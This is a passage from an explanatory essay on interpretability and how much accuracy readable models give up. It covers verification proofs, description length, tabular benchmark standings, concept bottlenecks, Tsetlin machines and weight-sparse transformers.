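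A proof can thus be long and exact or short and loose, and a better explanation improves the trade-off. If the explanation is wrong, the unexplained remainder is large and the guarantee is poor, so the guarantee also tests how faithful the explanation is. This test is more demanding than measuring fidelity on a sample, because the proof covers every input.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to build such a proof for deeper networks. A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one set of learned features for several layers. The proof carries an error limit from layer to layer:

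εₗ ≤ Kₗ × εₗ₋₁ + δₗ

Here εₗ is the largest possible error after layer *l*, Kₗ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and δₗ is the new error it adds. If every layer can double a difference and adds a new error of 0.01, the limit after ten layers is 0.01 × (2¹⁰ − 1) = 10.23, about a thousand times the error from one layer. In practice, many of these errors might cancel out, but the limit has to hold even if they don't.

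The new error arises when several learned features affect the same neuron, as in the example where "pointed objects" and "socks" had an effect only together. The paper uses this error to measure how much the learned features interact. It also mentions earlier work in which a more detailed explanation of a network gave a better guarantee with a proof of the same length.

The 2024 paper calls compounding errors with no recognisable structure a key obstacle. Its proofs also did little to shorten the part that covers how attention turns what it reads into an output, and they revealed nothing fundamentally new about the networks. So far, they work better for grading explanations than for finding them.

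### Estimates instead of proofs

The 2024 paper suggests replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of typical behaviour. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, works on "mechanistic estimates", which use a network's internal structure to calculate its average behaviour without running it on a large sample of inputs.

Suppose a model adds up 100 independent yes-or-no columns, each worth one point and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Testing every input would take 2¹⁰⁰ runs. But the total averages 50 with a standard deviation of 5, so a bell curve puts the chance of scoring at least 60 at about 2.9% (the exact figure is 2.8%). For at least 80, the same method gives 1.8 in a billion, which is about three times too high. A million random inputs would almost certainly include no such case, so even this rough estimate is more informative than the sample.

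Barceló and colleagues proved that counting exactly how many inputs a linear model accepts is #P-complete, but that a fast method can approximate the count as closely as desired. They also showed that, under standard assumptions, no such method exists for neural networks in general.

Estimates can be wrong when their assumptions are false. If all 100 columns always matched each other, the total would be either 0 or 100, and the chance of reaching 80 points would be 50%. An auditor who needs to rule out a rare failure would still want a guarantee, or at least a reason to trust the assumptions.

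### Measuring explanations in bits

Description length offers a way to score explanations that are short but imperfect. The score is the number of bits needed to write the explanation plus the number needed to correct its mistakes. Take the auditor's two copies of a lender's model, one that approved all 1,000 applicants and one that was a short rule list. Fidelity slightly favours the first (94% against 93%), but the corrections favour the second:

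| Copy | What the corrections must list | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone | 60 mistakes among 1,000 approvals | About 323 |
| Short rule list | 60 mistakes among 110 rejections and 10 among 890 approvals | About 182 |

The rule list gets the better score if writing it takes no more than about 141 extra bits. At 10 bits for each condition, that is enough for 14 conditions. With ten times as many applicants and the same error rates, the list could be about ten times as long.

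Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, apply this idea to the inside of a network. They set a minimum level of faithfulness and look for the shortest explanation that reaches it. Matching the network's outputs isn't enough. The description of each part must let someone reconstruct what that part does, which rules out empty descriptions such as "a mathematical function". The length of an explanation then has three components:

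total length = wiring between parts + the parts themselves + explaining the parts to a person

The odd-or-even model shows why splitting a network into parts can help. A table of its answers for all 20-column inputs takes 1,048,576 bits. But a chain of 19 copies of one small part gives the same answers. The part outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and its table takes 4 bits. Identifying the source of each input takes 6 bits, so the wiring takes 19 × 2 × 6 = 228 bits and the whole description takes 232. Gauderis and colleagues count such a split as an improvement if it saves at least as many bits as the extra bits needed to explain the parts to a person.

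The effort of reading a description is hard to measure because it depends on what the reader already knows. Under the framework, we don't need to measure it if we assume that capable models mostly use patterns people can understand, since shorter descriptions would then also be easier to read. The paper calls this assumption a conjecture and reports no experiments that test it.

It also relies on a mathematical result that any function a computer can calculate efficiently splits into simple parts, whose number grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. That number can still be in the billions. A short description can also be hard to use, since a few lines of code can take a computer years to run. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that standard measures of length don't account for this limit on human readers, and as a next step they suggest measures that allow for limited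 computing power.

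## What does readability cost in accuracy?

Few people will use a model that predicts badly, even if it has a short description that researchers can find. Rudin disagrees with Atzmueller and colleagues about how much accuracy readable models lose on tabular data, but both wrote before pretrained models led the rankings, so the comparisons they relied on are out of date.

### The current standings on tables

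Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) created *TabArena*, a public benchmark that its maintainers keep updating. They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51, rejecting, among others, duplicates, artificial data, and images or text turned into tables. The 51 tables have between 748 and 150,000 rows. The benchmark includes the explainable boosting machine, the additive model that builds its curves from many tiny trees.

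It ranks models by Elo rating, a system that chess players use. If one model's rating is *d* points above another's, it should win on a share of datasets equal to

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 400 points therefore means about ten wins for every loss. Elo ignores the size of each win, so the last column of the table below gives the average gap to the best model. If a model's error on a dataset is 0.20 and the lowest error is 0.16, the gap is 20%. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, list 99 entries at the end of October 2026, including these:

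| Entry | Type | Elo | Average gap to the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Foundation model | 1,859 | 7.6% |
| LightGBM, tuned | Boosted trees | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| Explainable boosting machine, tuned | Additive model | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Explainable boosting machine, default settings | Additive model | 1,192 | 22.2% |
| LightGBM, default settings | Boosted trees | 1,184 | 21.3% |
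| Linear model, tuned | Linear model | 988 | 33.8% |

"Tuned" here means the benchmark tried 200 other settings and averaged the predictions of several good ones. LightGBM, like the boosting machine, adds up many small trees, but each of its trees can combine several columns. LightGBM should beat the boosting machine on about 71% of datasets when both are tuned. With default settings, the two perform nearly equally well. Kumo-Tabular should beat the tuned boosting machine on about 98% of datasets.

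In the last column, the tuned boosting machine is only 3.5 percentage points behind LightGBM, and both are far behind the foundation models. Choosing the readable model over boosted trees therefore loses little accuracy, but boosted trees are no longer the best alternative. Seet and colleagues still write that boosted trees generally outperform deep networks on tables, which these standings contradict.

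The loss in accuracy has also grown. In the 2025 results for the same 51 datasets, the tuned boosting machine's average gap to the best entry was 14.4%. Some of the increase may come from having more entries to pick a winner from. By November 2026 the list had grown to 109 entries, and *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports that a new version of the model LimiX-2 was ahead of Kumo-Tabular.

The leaderboard has no single trees or rule lists, so these results don't show how much accuracy a short decision tree loses. A newer benchmark, BeyondArena, has 142 datasets and sometimes tests models on later periods or unfamiliar groups. Its results leave out the boosting machine, and its only readable models are linear. On classification, the tuned and averaged linear model has an average rank of 29.4 out of 41. An average that gives more weight to top places puts it at 16.6, so it must do very well on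 a few datasets.

### Where the gap is small and where it is large

The averages hide big differences between datasets. Some of Erickson and colleagues' 2025 results are below, with the first two models tuned. The ranking score is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| What the model predicts | Rows | Measure | Boosting machine | LightGBM | Best single model |
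|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trouble repaying debts | 150,000 | Ranking score | 86.5% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Repayment of home-equity loans | 10,459 | Ranking score | 79.9% | 79.9% | 80.1% |
| Bankruptcy of Polish companies | 5,910 | Ranking score | 96.4% | 95.7% | 98.1% |
| Whether a driver accepts a coupon | 12,684 | Ranking score | 80.7% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| Noise from a wing section | 1,503 | Error | 1.94 | 1.45 | 1.07 |
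| A property of protein structures | 45,730 | Error | 4.23 | 3.38 | 2.91 |
| Diamond prices | 53,940 | Error | 612 | 519 | 510 |

The number of rows doesn't explain the pattern. The boosting machine is almost level with the best model on the largest dataset, while on the small table about wing noise its error is nearly twice as large. The wing data have only five input columns and therefore ten pairs, few enough for an additive model to show them all. The missing accuracy probably comes from joint effects of three or more columns. For example, engineers describe this kind of noise using the ratio

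frequency × thickness of the air layer near the wing ÷ airspeed

If the noise peaks at a certain value of this ratio, the peak depends on all three columns at once. Someone who knows the physics could add the ratio as a column, and an additive model could then show the peak in a single curve. Erickson and colleagues tested the models without such columns and say that adding them could change the ranking.

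The close results on loans support Rudin, whose argument is about high-stakes decisions. But on a medical dataset in the same benchmark, with 1,014 records of risk during pregnancy, the readable boosting machine appears to do much worse. Its log loss, which penalises a model for giving the correct answer a low probability, is 0.557, compared with 0.405 for the best model. A simple vote among the most similar records also does better, at 0.490. This may be because the table has many nearly identical records, in which case looking up a similar one works better than learning a smooth pattern. A hospital would need to know whether new patients resemble old ones that closely.

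### A linear formula that misleads

A readable model can also be misleading. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that produce a separate linear formula for each row of a table. Suppose the true relationship is y = x₁ + 3x₂. For a row with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 4, y is 14. A network could get this answer with the correct weights, 1 and 3, or with weights of 7 and 0. The second formula is just as accurate for this row but suggests that x₂ doesn't matter.

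This happened in a test on artificial data. For one row, the two columns had true effects of 0.667 and 0.905, but the network gave them weights of −0.005 and 0.009, and nearly all of its prediction came from the constant. Its average squared error was still 0.0115, close to the lowest possible value of 0.0100.

Hammer and colleagues then added a penalty for formulas that fail to match the network's predictions on nearby rows. The weights became 0.656 and 0.913, and the error rose only to 0.0118. They report that the penalty improved predictions on a collection of real datasets. In these tests, making the formulas faithful to the network reduced accuracy little or not at all. But each formula is a local explanation, and the network that produces the formulas is still opaque.

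### Images and text need a vocabulary first

Without named columns, a readable model has to build its own vocabulary. Concept bottleneck models do this in two stages:

concept scores = g(image)

answer = f(concept scores)

People choose the concepts, such as "yellow throat" and "curved beak", and label the training images with them. The first stage, the network *g*, gives each concept a score between 0 and 1. The second stage, *f*, often a linear model, identifies the species from these scores alone. A reader can follow the second stage and correct a wrong score by hand to see whether the answer changes, but the first stage is still an ordinary deep network.

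The explanation is only correct if each score carries information about its own concept and nothing else. Suppose two species both have curved beaks, and the developers train both stages together. Training might push the "curved beak" score to 0.91 for one species and 0.93 for the other. The second stage can then compute

100 × (score − 0.92)

which gives −1 for the first species and +1 for the second. The model tells them apart perfectly and seems to do so by the curve of the beak, although both beaks are curved. Researchers call this problem leakage.

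Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 stops this leak, but the model then has to guess between the two species until someone adds a concept that distinguishes them. The loss of accuracy after rounding is therefore a rough measure of how much the model relied on unnamed information. The measure is rough because rounding also removes genuine uncertainty, such as when a branch hides half the beak.

The problem is harder for a language model, which needs concepts for grammar, facts, tone and anything else that helps to predict the next word. Developers can add unnamed channels for whatever their list of concepts misses. This recovers accuracy, but it also lets through information that no concept describes. To measure how much a concept layer reduces accuracy, developers would need to test the model with those channels switched off.

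### Eighty thousand readable clauses

Tsetlin machines avoid neural networks altogether and learn logical conditions directly from pixels and words. The version in Shende, Helin and colleagues (2026), in *Loss-Guided Tsetlin Machines*, works like this:

1. It turns each input into yes-or-no facts, such as whether a film review contains "awful" or whether a pixel is brighter than a certain level. It also includes the opposite of each fact.
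2. It builds clauses, each of which joins some of these facts with "and". A small counter for each fact determines whether the clause includes it, and rewards and penalties during training move the counter up or down.
3. Every clause that is true for an input adds its weight to the total for each class. The class with the highest total wins. If several labels can apply at once, the machine predicts all those with a positive total.

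With 10,000 clauses, the machine correctly classified 88.6% of IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, up from 85.5% with the older training method. Fine-tuned transformers have scored above 95% on this test since 2019, so the machine makes more than twice as many mistakes as they do.

For CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the machine used 80,000 clauses to detect 40 attributes such as hats and moustaches. Its average F1 score, which penalises both missed attributes and false alarms, was 63.9%, compared with 55.2% for the older method. Shende and colleagues compared their machine only with other Tsetlin machines, so the CelebA result doesn't show how much accuracy the machine loses relative to a neural network.

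A single clause about words is easy to read, but 80,000 clauses about pixels are too many, so Shende and colleagues add the clauses up into a heat map for each face attribute and a word cloud for each type of review. In the word cloud, "worst" scores −0.71 and "wonderfully" scores 0.84. The name "greene" scores 0.46, which shows that the machine has learned a chance pattern in the training data.

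However, adding up the clauses hides how the words combine. Suppose a machine has two clauses:

| Clause | Vote for "positive review" |
|---|---|
| Contains "good" and doesn't contain "not" | +1 |
| Contains "good" and contains "not" | −1 |

The two votes for "good" cancel out, so its total is 0. "Not" gets −2, because its absence supports a positive review and its presence counts against one. "Not" has no effect in a review without "good", but a reader of the word cloud would conclude from these totals that "good" is irrelevant and "not" is always bad. The published pictures are also averages over ten training runs, so they don't exactly describe any one machine. They are useful summaries, but much less complete than the clauses.

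### Setting most weights to zero

Leo Gao's team at OpenAI trained transformers with far fewer nonzero weights than usual (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). At each step, the training program updates all the weights, then sets all but the largest in each matrix to zero. It starts with a normal network and gradually keeps fewer weights. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

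The models learned from Python code. To compare them with ordinary, dense models, the team wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other part of the model was fixed at its average activity. When the sparse and dense models had about the same overall loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. Removing only the circuit's parts severely damaged performance on the task.

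The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One neuron responds to both kinds of mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit's main parts have 41 connections in all, so this task doesn't explain everything they do.

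Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.1. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among a hundred give 0.02, so the model would close the longer nested list with one bracket instead of two. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then found it in the full model. The same kind of input also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. The successful prediction is strong evidence for the explanation because nobody had looked for this mistake before.

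The comparison at equal loss leaves out the main drawback of sparse models, which is the computing power they need. Training updates even the weights that are then reset to zero, so if one weight in a thousand is nonzero, a model with 10 million nonzero weights has 10 billion to update. Gao and colleagues call such models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the leading models. If the total number of weights is fixed, making a model sparser also makes its predictions worse. Larger models improve the trade-off between readability and accuracy, but the team has had difficulty keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

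The factor of 16 also depends on counting connections between individual neurons and channels, which suits sparse models. Dense models might have smaller circuits if researchers split them into parts other than neurons and channels. In early experiments, the team trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with small translators between the two models' layers, so that the sparse model could help explain the dense one.

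A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights instead of circuits and found that people can interpret a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in dense models. The share of explained weights is easy to overstate because the zeros need no explanation. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero and people understand half of those, they have explained 99.95% of all weights but only half of the nonzero ones. A single weight can also belong to many circuits and do something different in each.

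### A readable form and a readable size

These models pay for readability in two ways, because a model can have a readable form and still be too long to read:

total cost = (best opaque accuracy − best accuracy in the readable form) + (best accuracy in the readable form − best accuracy at a readable size)

A large enough decision tree can reproduce the odd-or-even model exactly, but limiting the tree to a readable size lowers accuracy by about 50 percentage points. An additive model with pair terms loses just as much accuracy because of its form, so allowing more terms of the same kind wouldn't help.

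TabArena measures only the accuracy lost by restricting a model to the additive form. It selects settings for accuracy, without favoring models that use fewer terms. Each of its boosting machines is an average of at least eight models. When these models predict a number, their average is still additive, but it contains every pair term that any of them uses. An average of predicted probabilities is only approximately additive. Even models of the same form can differ greatly in how much a person has to read, as the pneumonia and readmission models did.

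For weight-sparse transformers, size also adds to the human work of interpretation. If each circuit took a day, 10,000 behaviours would take one person about 45 working years. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, and chose these because they looked simple.

### What would show that training can close the gap

More training can help if a readable model lacks data or if the algorithm has missed a better solution, but it can't make an additive model with only pairwise interactions represent a three-way effect. For tabular data, researchers could test whether more data helps by using a foundation model to label a huge number of realistic new rows, much as TREPAN did with a neural network, and training a readable model on them. The result would be persuasive if additive models with at most 50 terms, or trees with at most 20 leaves, had errors within a few per cent of the best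 model's on average across TabArena's 51 datasets. If the gap on the wing data remained however many rows they added, the readable model's form would be the problem.

For language, the result would have to come from a much larger sparse model than today's. A reasonable target is a model with a billion nonzero weights, trained on general text, that matches a dense model's loss and its scores on ordinary tasks while using at most ten times as much computing power. Researchers would need to choose at random which behaviours to explain, and the circuits would have to stay about as small as those in today's sparse models for tasks of similar difficulty.

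They should also train versions with 10 million and 100 million nonzero weights to see the trend. If the extra computation stays level or falls while the circuits stay small, training can probably close the gap. If the circuits grow as the model improves, a model as capable as today's best would again be too large to read, even with most of its weights at zero.
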